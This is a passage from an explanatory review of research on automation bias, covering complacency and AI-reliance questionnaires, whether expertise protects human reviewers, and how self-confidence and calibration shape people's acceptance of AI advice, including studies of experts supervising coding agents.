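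In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993), Singh and colleagues gave a task of this kind to 24 people who were not pilots. Among those with high complacency potential, people with higher scores tended to catch fewer of the automation's failures (r = −.42). The researchers called the relationship modest. It is also very uncertain. If half of the participants counted as high scorers, the figure comes from 12 people, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.80 to +.20. Participants also caught significantly fewer failures when the automation's accuracy stayed constant than when it varied.

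Gawron describes a larger experiment that Prinzel and three colleagues published in 2001. Forty undergraduates did the same three kinds of task in two 40-minute sessions, a day apart. The researchers split them at the median score on the 1993 scale, and the high scorers did worse at monitoring the automated system.

The high scorers also did worse at the joystick task, which had no automation, and this weakens the apparent support for the scale. If they had been neglecting the gauges because they trusted the automation, they should have had more attention to spare for the joystick. Doing badly at both suggests a more general problem, such as poor concentration or low effort. Scores on the complacency scale also correlated with the students' answers to other questionnaires, at .60 with proneness to boredom and at .71 with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. These correlations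 are surprisingly high for statements about cash machines and aircraft, and with 40 students they may not hold up elsewhere. If they do, the scale may have predicted missed failures because it identified inattentive people, whatever they thought of automation.

A much larger experiment suggests that high expectations of automation can also be an advantage. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, had 225 people search for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated aid whose accuracy varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more than others did when the aid's accuracy changed, trusting it more when it improved and less when it got worse.

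This is a reason for organisations choosing reviewers not to assume that a sceptic is the safer choice. A sceptic who barely notices that a system has deteriorated may be no more useful than an enthusiast who does notice. The difference between the two groups also disappeared when the experimenters changed what people believed caused the aid's errors, so it is hardly a fixed feature of the person. Pop and colleagues concluded that blaming errors on something outside the aid helps people understand when it does well or badly. However, these results concern how much people said they trusted the aid, so they don't show which group let more weapons through.

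Trust in the specific aid a person is using should predict behaviour better than general trust in machines. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants' trust in an aid correlated at .45 with how often they followed its advice, leaving about 80% of the variance unexplained. They followed the advice in 68% of trials when the automation was wrong, compared with 75% of a set of ordinary trials. Participants who followed the aid more often also tended to score better overall (*r* = .62), so frequent compliance in this task was not necessarily a sign of bias.

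### Questionnaires about chatbots

Most of the older scales concern automation in general and were designed with cockpits and cash machines in mind. In 2025 and 2026, several teams published questionnaires specifically about generative AI. Verí (2026) reviews many of them in *Beyond AI Literacy* and warns against treating trust, reliance and dependency as interchangeable. S-TIAS, a short trust scale, measures whether people consider a system trustworthy and predicts their intention to rely on it. A scale by Hou and colleagues distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative reliance during problem solving. The Generative AI Dependency Scale measures a harmful pattern of use. Neither trust nor dependency is direct evidence that a person can do a task correctly.

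Dependency is the easiest of these to mistake for automation bias. LLM-D12, a scale of dependency on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), has separate parts for instrumental dependency (roughly, needing a chatbot to get work done) and relational dependency (roughly, being attached to it as a companion). Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) tested a Turkish translation on 387 regular users with an average age of 25 in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*. A Spanish version also exists (*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, 2026). As with frequent use, a high score doesn't mean that the person accepts the chatbot's answers without checking them.

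Some of the new scales come closer to measuring whether people check the output. The Generative AI Reliance Types Scale, from *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), includes statements on critical evaluation, such as "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources." It also includes statements about deliberate use, such as setting aside blocks of time for working with the AI or planning which sections to draft with it. Students can be very organised in their use of AI without ever catching an error, so the statements on critical evaluation are the relevant ones for predicting automation bias.

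The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale has some of the best behavioural evidence. Lau and colleagues developed it in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* and divided its 13 statements into three groups, covering verification, motivation to understand how AI works, and reflection on AI's wider effects. Scores had only small or negligible correlations with AI dependency and attitudes to AI, which supports the view that critical thinking in AI use is distinct from both.

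In their last study, participants judged statements from a chatbot as correct, incorrect or "unsure". Some statements had a working link to a relevant source, while others had no link, a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. People with higher scores on the scale judged more statements correctly, but the scale explained only 6% of the variance in accuracy, a correlation of about .25. With that correlation, about 58 of every 100 people in the upper half on the questionnaire would also be in the upper half on accuracy.

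The scale predicted accuracy best when there was no usable source, explaining 8% of the variance. When there was a good source, it explained about 1%, which was not statistically significant, although the verification statements alone explained 3%. Lau and colleagues think that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere when the chatbot supplied none. They may be right, but "unsure" never counted as a correct answer, so a greater willingness to guess would also have raised accuracy. The scale explained only 2% of the variance in how often participants said they had verified statements during the task, even though verification is one of the main things it is meant to measure.

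### Choosing a scale

The Monitoring half of AICP-R is probably the best of these scales for research on complacency with automation in general, because its statements are about failing to watch a system. Researchers should report Alleviating Workload separately and use it, if at all, to study who chooses to switch automation on. The 1993 scale is now mainly useful for comparison with older studies, and anyone who uses it should first check how its statements group in their sample.

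Propensity to Trust Machines suits studies of how people first react to an unfamiliar system. Once they have used the system for a while, a questionnaire about their trust in that particular system makes more sense. The all-or-none part of the Perfect Automation Schema may help to identify people who will abandon an aid after one visible mistake, though its internal consistency is too low for decisions about individuals. For chatbots, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale has at least some link to accuracy in a realistic task, and dependency scales are better suited to questions about excessive use. (Trust in AI as a predictor in chatbot experiments comes up later, with thinking style.)

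None of these questionnaires is good enough to select reviewers. Verí found no evidence to validate a cut-off score for workplace use. The correlations with behaviour are small or based on very few people. They are also weak evidence of skill, because a reviewer can sincerely believe in checking everything and still not recognise a wrong drug dose.

Using these questionnaires to select staff also gives applicants a reason to shade their answers, which research volunteers don't have. Lau and colleagues found almost no relationship between scores on their scale and the tendency to present oneself favourably, but their participants weren't applying for a job. An applicant for a post checking AI output can easily guess that the employer wants them to disagree that monitoring is a waste of time.

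## Whether expertise and experience protect

Expertise partly protects against automation bias. Experts catch some errors that novices miss, but wrong advice misleads experts too. In an experiment with 140 radiologists, years of experience did not predict how much an AI system helped or harmed their work.

### Years, skill and time with the aid

"Experienced" can mean having spent many years in a job, being good at the task, or having used a particular aid for a long time, and a person can have one of these without the others. A radiologist with 25 years in practice may have spent most of them reading knee scans and started using an AI program for chest X-rays last week, while a trainee may have read chest X-rays with that program every day for a year. Only a test would show which of them reads chest X-rays better.

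Most studies record years of experience, because that is easy to ask about. Measuring skill requires testing people without the automated aid, and few researchers do so for this purpose. Other studies combine several measures into one score. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, rated 20 professionals' expertise in data science from 28 questions about their years of experience, their confidence, and how often they did such work with and without AI. A high score could therefore come partly from long service or heavy use of AI tools, and nobody tested the participants' skill beforehand.

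Experience with the particular aid is the least studied of all. (General knowledge of how AI works and fails is a separate matter, covered later under AI literacy.)

### Why experts might resist bad advice

An expert can often form an answer without the aid and so can notice when wrong advice conflicts with it, but a novice may have nothing to compare the advice with. The theory of technology dominance (1998) similarly predicts that people with little experience of a task are more likely to over-rely on automation.

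*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings that support the theory that expertise protects against automation bias. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with it. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people predict students' performance with an AI's help, and those who knew more about the subject moved further away from its wrong predictions.

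Experts also seem to give less weight to algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

Even a very good independent answer may not justify overriding an accurate AI. Suppose that a person is right on a share *p* of yes/no cases, that the AI is right on a share *q*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree:

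chance that the AI is right = *q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

For an AI that is right 95% of the time, this gives:

| Person's accuracy without the AI | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 93% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 98% | 28% |

An expert who is right 90% of the time should still side with a more accurate AI if all they know is that it disagrees with them. To override it, they need a reason from the case itself, such as a fracture they can see that the AI has not marked. General competence justifies an override only when it exceeds the AI's, and fewer experts will meet that condition as AI systems improve.

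### Why experience might make things worse

Someone who has done the same check thousands of times may do it without much thought. An expert may also feel too sure of a quick glance to look properly, though overconfidence can equally lead people to dismiss advice. (The next section deals with self-confidence.)

Long experience with an accurate aid creates a different problem, because users remember its record as better than it is. If an AI makes a mistake in one case in 200, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a week will meet an error about once a month. If they miss half of these errors, they will notice one every two months and count the rest as successes. Long-standing users of a very accurate aid have also rarely seen it fail, and seeing it fail was the experience that affected people most in the study by Manzey and colleagues. Long-standing users of a poor aid, by contrast, have had plenty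 of reasons to check. The length of someone's experience with an aid may therefore matter less than what happened during that time.

Experience can also help people defend their judgments without improving the judgments themselves. A column in The Transmitter describes property professionals who had shown a bias but insisted that they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. An expert's claim to have checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

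### Less experienced people lean on aids more

Two experiments in radiology support the theory of technology dominance. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists at three levels of experience read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level, but least among the very experienced. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave advice on chest X-rays to radiologists and physicians with less expertise in reading them. Wrong advice misled people in both groups, and the less expert physicians followed it more often.

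The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues extends this to pathology and also shows how hard such results are to interpret. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them practising pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detection program that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

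The AI reduced the participants' typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. An estimate counted as a clear mistake if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided judgments, the participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This rate is not comparable with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students obeyed, because the 560 judgments include all those in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong alone. The rate would be higher if the denominator included only cases in which wrong advice could have changed a right answer to a wrong one. However, some of the 38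 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give exactly the same number, so an estimate near the 25% cutoff can cross it by chance.

To examine the effect of experience, the researchers used a reliance score, a variant of the weight on advice that always falls between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.51. They sorted participants into four bands by years of experience: under 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15. Each step up was associated with a score 0.06 lower, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.09. That adds up to a difference of 0.18 between the bottom and top bands, which is a fair amount on this scale. But only two of the 28 participants were in the bottom band, while 15 were in the top one. The ten-second countdown raised reliance by 0.06, about the same as the difference between one experience band and the next.

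The score also ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and then answers 30%. The pathologist has moved away from the AI's estimate, but the formula divides the 10-point change by the sum of that change and the remaining 30-point gap, giving a reliance of 0.25. People whose estimates vary more from day to day will therefore tend to score higher, whatever they think of the AI. If less experienced pathologists are less consistent, that could explain some of the difference between the bands.

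The 0.06 measures reliance on all the AI's advice, right or wrong. Experienced pathologists may have been better at rejecting the AI's wrong figures, or they may just have changed their estimates less in general, as Logg's forecasters did.

### Experts are misled too

Tschandl and colleagues (2020) tested clinicians diagnosing skin cancer from images. Faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts, while good AI support helped the least experienced most. The false fire message in Mosier and Skitka's simulator also fooled nearly all the professional pilots, but the experiment had no novices for comparison, so it can't show whether the pilots' training gave them any advantage.

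Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) studied computer prompts that marked suspicious areas on mammograms in breast screening. The prompts helped weaker readers find the easier cancers, but stronger readers missed more of the difficult ones when they had the prompts. Omission errors are a plausible explanation. If the computer leaves a difficult cancer unmarked, a weak reader would probably have missed it anyway, but a strong reader who would have found it alone may take the missing mark as reassurance and overlook it. Reviewers A and B, described earlier, differed in the same way. The advice caused more errors for B, who would have given more correct answers without it.

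But luck alone can produce this pattern. If 100 equally skilled readers each get 80% of cases right in the long run, about 20 of them will get at least 18 of 20 unaided cases right through luck, with an average of 18.4. If everyone then reads 20 more cases with an aid that has no effect, this group's average will fall to 16, as if the aid had harmed them. The 20 or so readers who first got 14 or fewer right will rise from an average of about 13.3 to 16, as if it had helped them. To avoid this effect, called regression to the mean, researchers must rank people on one set of unaided cases and measure the change on another.

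In the experiment with 140 radiologists, participants judged the likelihood of 15 findings on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without an AI. Their error was the distance between their estimate and the true probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the analysts used the same cases to rank the radiologists and to measure the AI's effect, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about a third of a point to the AI's benefit. When they used separate cases, they found no significant relationship between the two. Any finding that an aid helps weak readers and hurts strong ones, including the one from breast screening, needs to be checked with separate cases before anyone relies on it.

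The AI did affect the radiologists differently, from raising one's average error by 1.3 points to lowering another's by 1.4. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. If the analysts had known each radiologist's effect in advance, they could have separated a half whose error fell by 0.47 points on average from a half whose error rose by 0.36. They tried to predict the halves from whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in the chest and had used AI tools before. Error fell by 0.07 points in the half predicted to benefit more and by 0.09 in the other half. These facts were useless as predictors, together or separately.

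This is good evidence that experience doesn't predict how much a radiologist gains from AI, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the measure combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A radiologist who followed all the advice and one who ignored it all could both score near zero. All the participants were radiologists, so the experiment can't show how AI would affect someone who had never learned to read an X-ray.

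For most of the findings, radiologists who made smaller errors alone also made smaller errors with the AI, which is useful for an employer to know. A skilled reader may be no less affected by AI than an unskilled one but still do better work with it.

### Experts working with AI agents

In the experiments so far, the aid gave one answer per case. AI agents carry out many steps of a project themselves, which changes people's role. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent "still make the decisions that matter". Anthropic's researchers tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who’s Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026).

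Fifty people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate what an advisory programme had done for the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand it or end it. On the way, they made four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

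- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to adjust for differences in the farms' yields or to compare changes over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- whether to weight farms by production or equally.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also required it to stay honest and to switch options if the data clearly supported the other one.

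The participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both options were defensible, so this was deference but not error. Because the figure doesn't measure how often people accept wrong advice, comparing it with the mammography results would be misleading. It does show that these professionals let an agent settle most of the judgment calls in their own field.

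More experienced participants seem to have been no more independent of the AI agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, states that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This result is useful but weak, because a trial with 50 participants could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also followed the agent 86% of the time, which left little room for differences between them to show.

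The participants' expertise also had limits. They knew the statistics but not farming, and KIberblick notes that nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have had a firmer view on whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost, since that is partly a question about farms.

The trial also bears on the claim that an independent answer protects people. Among participants who had already taken a side when the agent argued for the other one, 60% switched, so having their own opinion protected only some of them. The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An expert's ability to reach an answer alone can't help much if the agent always states its preference first.

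IT之家 also reports that 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious errors in method or coding, compared with 6% of those done with it. An expert who sees an agent write sound code has some reason to defer to it on how to weight the farms, even though skill at coding doesn't guarantee good judgment about weighting.

Ma and colleagues gave people an agent that did make a mistake. Their 20 participants, all from one large technology company, included data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers. They had 30 minutes to build a model of which employees would leave a firm, and they thought aloud as they worked. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated. Unless participants intervened, the agent tended to make up the missing information from columns in the data and then use the same columns to predict it. For example, it might count everyone who worked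 long hours as having left and then find that long hours predict leaving. The resulting model would appear to be about 90% accurate, but that figure would not measure how well it predicted real departures. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices. Experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and scrutinised its output. Only four participants, all experts, gave the agent critical guidance when reviewing its work. Two experts and no novices realised that their model was circular. On questions about what they had built, experts scored an average of 51% and novices 22%.

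Three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them, a senior data scientist with more than ten years in the role, handed the work to three subagents, looked at none of their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result. In this group, experts with more years in their role were not more careful. Of the four who gave critical guidance, one had spent more than ten years in their current role, compared with three of the four who did not give it. With only eight people, this difference could easily be chance.

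The experts were not particularly sceptical either. Seven of the eight belonged to the group with higher trust in AI, and across all 20 participants, expertise and trust correlated at .51. Most of the experts who examined the agent's work closely were also quite willing to delegate to it.

Careful checking also took time. The seven participants who best understood their work had finished 30% of the required output on average, against 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. A careful expert might therefore look like the slowest worker in a job with a quota. The experts' notebooks were only slightly more valid than the novices', at 59% against 50%.

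In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. Experts should know which check would reveal a particular fault and what its result means, while novices lack that knowledge, but the experiment did not compare the two groups.

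### Seeing the error in the case at hand

These results make more sense if expertise protects people from particular errors but provides little general resistance to advice. For example, a pharmacist checking AI summaries against patients' letters will spot a dose ten times higher than anyone prescribes, even without opening the letter, while a clerk may miss it. But if the summary gives 20 mg instead of 10 mg, and both are normal doses, the pharmacist has to open the letter to find the mistake, and a clerk who opens it can see the mistake just as well.

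The radiology experiments by Dratsch's and Gaube's groups fit this account. The evidence against the advice was in the image, and people who were better at reading images followed the wrong advice less. The think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues fits even better, because it shows that expertise doesn't protect people when they don't use it. Any data scientist could have found the circular model, but only by looking at how the agent had built it, which some experts never did.

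The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues is also consistent with it, though it is not a strong test. Neither option was a mistake, so the participants had no error to detect with their expertise, and they mostly went along with the agent. People might also accept a reasonable suggestion because they don't much mind which option they take, but be better at rejecting one that is plainly wrong.

The skin cancer results are harder to judge. They fit this account if the AI's bad advice misled experts mainly on images that were ambiguous even to them, but count against it if experts abandoned diagnoses that should have been obvious. The experiment with 140 radiologists is also inconclusive, because the experienced radiologists may have caught more of the AI's errors while also rejecting more of its good advice.

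Two findings don't fit so neatly. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI across all its advice, which suggests some general resistance, unless inconsistent estimates account for the difference. The breast-screening result is harder to reconcile because, unless it is an artefact of how the analysts ranked the readers, people who could find difficult cancers alone stopped finding them once a computer was marking the images. In that case, being able to recognise an error is not enough when the aid changes where people look, and expertise may help least against omission errors. An expert may notice that wrong advice looks odd, but a missing alert gives them nothing to react to, so they have to keep searching as if they had no aid.

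A direct test would give experts and novices the same aid, seeded with two kinds of error. Specialists could spot the first kind immediately from what they know, while the second would look plausible to anyone who hadn't opened the source. If expertise helps only with errors that specialist knowledge exposes, experts should do much better than novices on the first kind and hardly better on the second. If they do better on both, they probably also check more, and experience would protect more generally than the studies so far suggest.

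## Self-confidence and misjudged ability

A reviewer who spots a possible error still has to trust their own judgement over the system's. Whether they do depends partly on how good they think they are at the task, and many people misjudge their own ability.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The best-known account of this comes from John Lee and Neville Moray's process-control research in the early 1990s. They had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could leave the controllers on or work by hand, and faults sometimes made one option worse than the other. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee and Moray compared these ratings with when the operators used the controllers.

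The result is usually put as a rule: people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, write it as a difference score:

preference for automation = trust in the automation − self-confidence

A positive score predicts automatic control, and a negative score predicts manual control.

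Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a model based on the two ratings explained between 61% and 87% of the variance in the use of the controllers. The questionnaires in the previous sections explained far less, but the comparison is unfair because the model also included each operator's individual bias and, as Gao and Lee explain, their previous use of the automation. People tend to stick with what they were doing, so a model that includes what someone did a few minutes ago will predict well whatever that person thinks of the machine. The figure shows how closely a researcher can follow operators' choices during an experiment, but not how well a rating taken today would identify next month's over-reliant operators.

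An operator can use an automatic controller without accepting its mistakes, by leaving it on and continuing to watch it. In Lee's last experiment, operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it.

Gao and Lee added a threshold to the rule, so that a person switches only when the gap between trust and self-confidence is large enough. They tested the model on data from 24 people running a simulated orange-juice plant, who tended to stay in one mode for a whole four-minute trial. It accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance, though Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data. If people reviewing AI output behave similarly, a reviewer who has been accepting the output may keep doing so after a small loss of trust.

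The pasteuriser experiments are old, and at least one related finding did not replicate. A 1996 study of how trust develops found that faith in the machine was the best predictor of overall trust. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated that study in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and did not find this. They did not test the difference score.

### A skilled doubter and a confident novice

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 yes/no cases with an AI that is right on 80. Reviewer F is very good at the task but doubts their own ability, while reviewer G is poor at it but very sure of their answers. Both trust the AI equally and follow the rule whenever they disagree with the AI. Their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

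| | Reviewer F | Reviewer G |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 90% | 60% |
| Self-confidence, out of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | +15 | −10 |
| Answer they choose when they disagree | the AI's | their own |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 8 |

Out of 100 cases, F would have got 90 right alone but gets only 80 right by deferring to the AI. G would have got 80 right by deferring but gets only 60 right without deferring. G looks much safer when judged by the rate of accepting wrong advice, but makes twice as many mistakes overall. The eight wrong answers G accepts are cases where G made the same mistake as the AI.

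If each reviewer's confidence matched their accuracy, F would score −15 and G would score +15. F would then keep all 90 right answers and accept only two of the AI's errors. G would reach 80% accuracy but catch none of the AI's 20 errors. Accurate self-knowledge therefore protects a skilled reviewer from bad advice but gives an unskilled one good reason to defer to the AI.

Real reviewers can also be confident about some cases and doubtful about others, and this matters more than their average. Researchers often measure the match between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error. They group a person's answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

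expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Say someone gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and another ten at 60% confidence and gets six right. Their calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10. Lower is better, but a reviewer who reports 80% confidence on every case and is right on 80% of them scores a perfect 0, even though their confidence doesn't help them decide which of the AI's outputs to reject.

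### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing*, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, tests whether misjudging one's own ability affects reliance on AI advice. It focuses on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. In the first part of the experiment, 249 people answered each of six logical reasoning questions twice, before and after seeing AI advice. The advice was right on four questions and wrong on two. Participants then guessed how many of their final answers were right.

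| | Underrated themselves | Judged accurately | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Relative AI reliance (wrong answers changed to the AI's right one) | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance (right answers kept against wrong advice) | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The researchers concluded that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. The overraters did accept right advice less than half as often as the others. But they weren't any better at resisting wrong advice, so a high opinion of themselves gave them no visible protection against automation bias. (With two pieces of wrong advice per person, the figures for relative self-reliance are rough.)

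It is unclear whether misjudging one's ability affects reliance on the AI or the reverse, because participants rated themselves after the advice and the researchers scored those ratings against the same six answers. Suppose two people both guess that they got four right. The study would count one as an underrater if she accepted the AI's good advice and got five, and the other as an overrater if he rejected it and got three. They rated themselves the same, so their labels differ only because one of them relied on the advice.

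Some participants then had a tutorial that showed them their mistakes on four further questions. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average gap between guessed and actual score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Overraters also seemed to handle advice somewhat better afterwards, though the improvement did not reach the study's threshold for significance. Underraters did much worse, with their accuracy falling from 73% to 55%. When the advice was wrong, they kept only 30% of their right answers, down from 72%.

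He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made underraters overconfident or averse to the AI. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, since many people probably counted as underraters because they had done unusually well on the first six questions. The before-and-after comparison covers only people who had the tutorial, so it can't rule this out. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between all participants who had the tutorial and all those who didn't.

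### Teaching people how sure to be

A better test measures confidence before people see any advice. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma, Shi and colleagues asked participants to predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 20 profiles, participants gave an answer and a confidence level from 50% to 100%, then saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles.

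In the first study, of 94 people, those with a larger calibration error made more wrong decisions both when the AI was wrong (rank correlation .34) and when it was right (.40). Poor calibration was therefore associated with both overreliance and underreliance. Some of this association surely reflects skill, because the scores include cases where participants had already answered wrongly on their own.

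The second study compared three ways of improving calibration in 241 people working without AI. One group explained why their answers might be wrong, another placed bets on their answers, and a third practised on 20 profiles with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. The explanations and the feedback reduced calibration error, while betting made no clear difference. Participants who had no help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explanation and feedback groups rated theirs. Asking reviewers whether they know their own limits is therefore unlikely to reveal much about how well calibrated they are.

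In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that displayed its own confidence, and about half of them had the feedback session first. The feedback group rejected good advice less often and was more accurate, but it did not accept bad advice significantly less often. Feedback had taught people to side with whoever was more confident, which helps when the AI's confidence is a good guide. When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, people who had received feedback made more errors than those who had not.

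This is a serious limitation for reducing automation bias, because reviewers most need to catch confident errors. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from calibration. The feedback session gave people 20 extra practice cases with the right answers, and their accuracy before they saw the advice was also higher.

Later work still treats self-confidence as changeable. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) criticises earlier research for treating it as fixed and proposes deliberately shaping it to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. If a short session can change a person's confidence, a single confidence rating is a poor basis for choosing a reviewer.

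### What knowledge workers report

Evidence from ordinary jobs is consistent with the pasteurisation experiments, but it is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The workers, who described 936 real tasks, reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task.

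Surveys like this can cover work that no laboratory reproduces, and they can show when people feel they are thinking critically, but not whether anyone caught an error. The same people rated their confidence and described their thinking, so someone who likes to see themselves as competent may also describe themselves as careful. As with Mosier and Skitka's pilots, people's questionnaire answers may not match what they did.

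The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking could also reflect sensible behaviour. A worker who asks a chatbot to alphabetize a list has good reason to be confident in it and little reason to think hard.

### Advice changes confidence

Confidence also changes while people work with an AI. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles. Participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and decided whether to take it. The AI's performance improved or worsened at puzzle 20, depending on the group.

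Chong reports in *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* that poor AI performance lowered people's self-confidence, and that self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. By the trust-minus-confidence rule, reliance depends on the difference between trust in the AI and self-confidence, so someone whose trust and self-confidence fall equally will rely on the AI as much as before. Someone whose self-confidence falls further than their trust will rely on it more, even though its performance has worsened.

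*To Err Is AI!* (2024) found that changes in users' confidence were clearly related to whether they and the AI agreed. Someone who says they are 90% sure after seeing the AI's answer may be that confident mostly because the AI agreed with them.

It is reasonable to become more confident after getting good advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), the advice was right in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, and participants' accuracy and their confidence in the correct answer both increased. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that confidence also rises when the advice is nearly always wrong.

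Their five experiments involved 3,132 people and six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that their AI model would get wrong and let participants decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI.

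Only one experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with access to an AI's bad advice. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, so access to the advice still about doubled confidence. The payments led people to consult the AI less and give more correct answers.

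These results show overreliance, but they are weaker evidence of automation bias. Few people remember what vehicle a film character drives, and the researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up. An AI that is almost always wrong is also unusual, and "I don't know" answers might not drop as sharply with a mostly accurate one. Because participants rated their confidence after answering, the ratings can't show whether people who were more confident beforehand resisted the advice better.

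*The ChatGPT confidence gap*, a blog post summarising two studies of 246 and 452 people, reports that using AI improved people's performance but raised their confidence more. People at every skill level overestimated their results to a similar degree. If this is right, people's estimates of how well they did with an AI's help are a poor guide to their skill.

### When to ask

A tester should measure a person's confidence before showing them the advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) did this by asking participants to judge which of four colours had the most dots and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise both their answer and their rating. The first rating shows how confident they were without advice, and any later change shows how the advice affected them.

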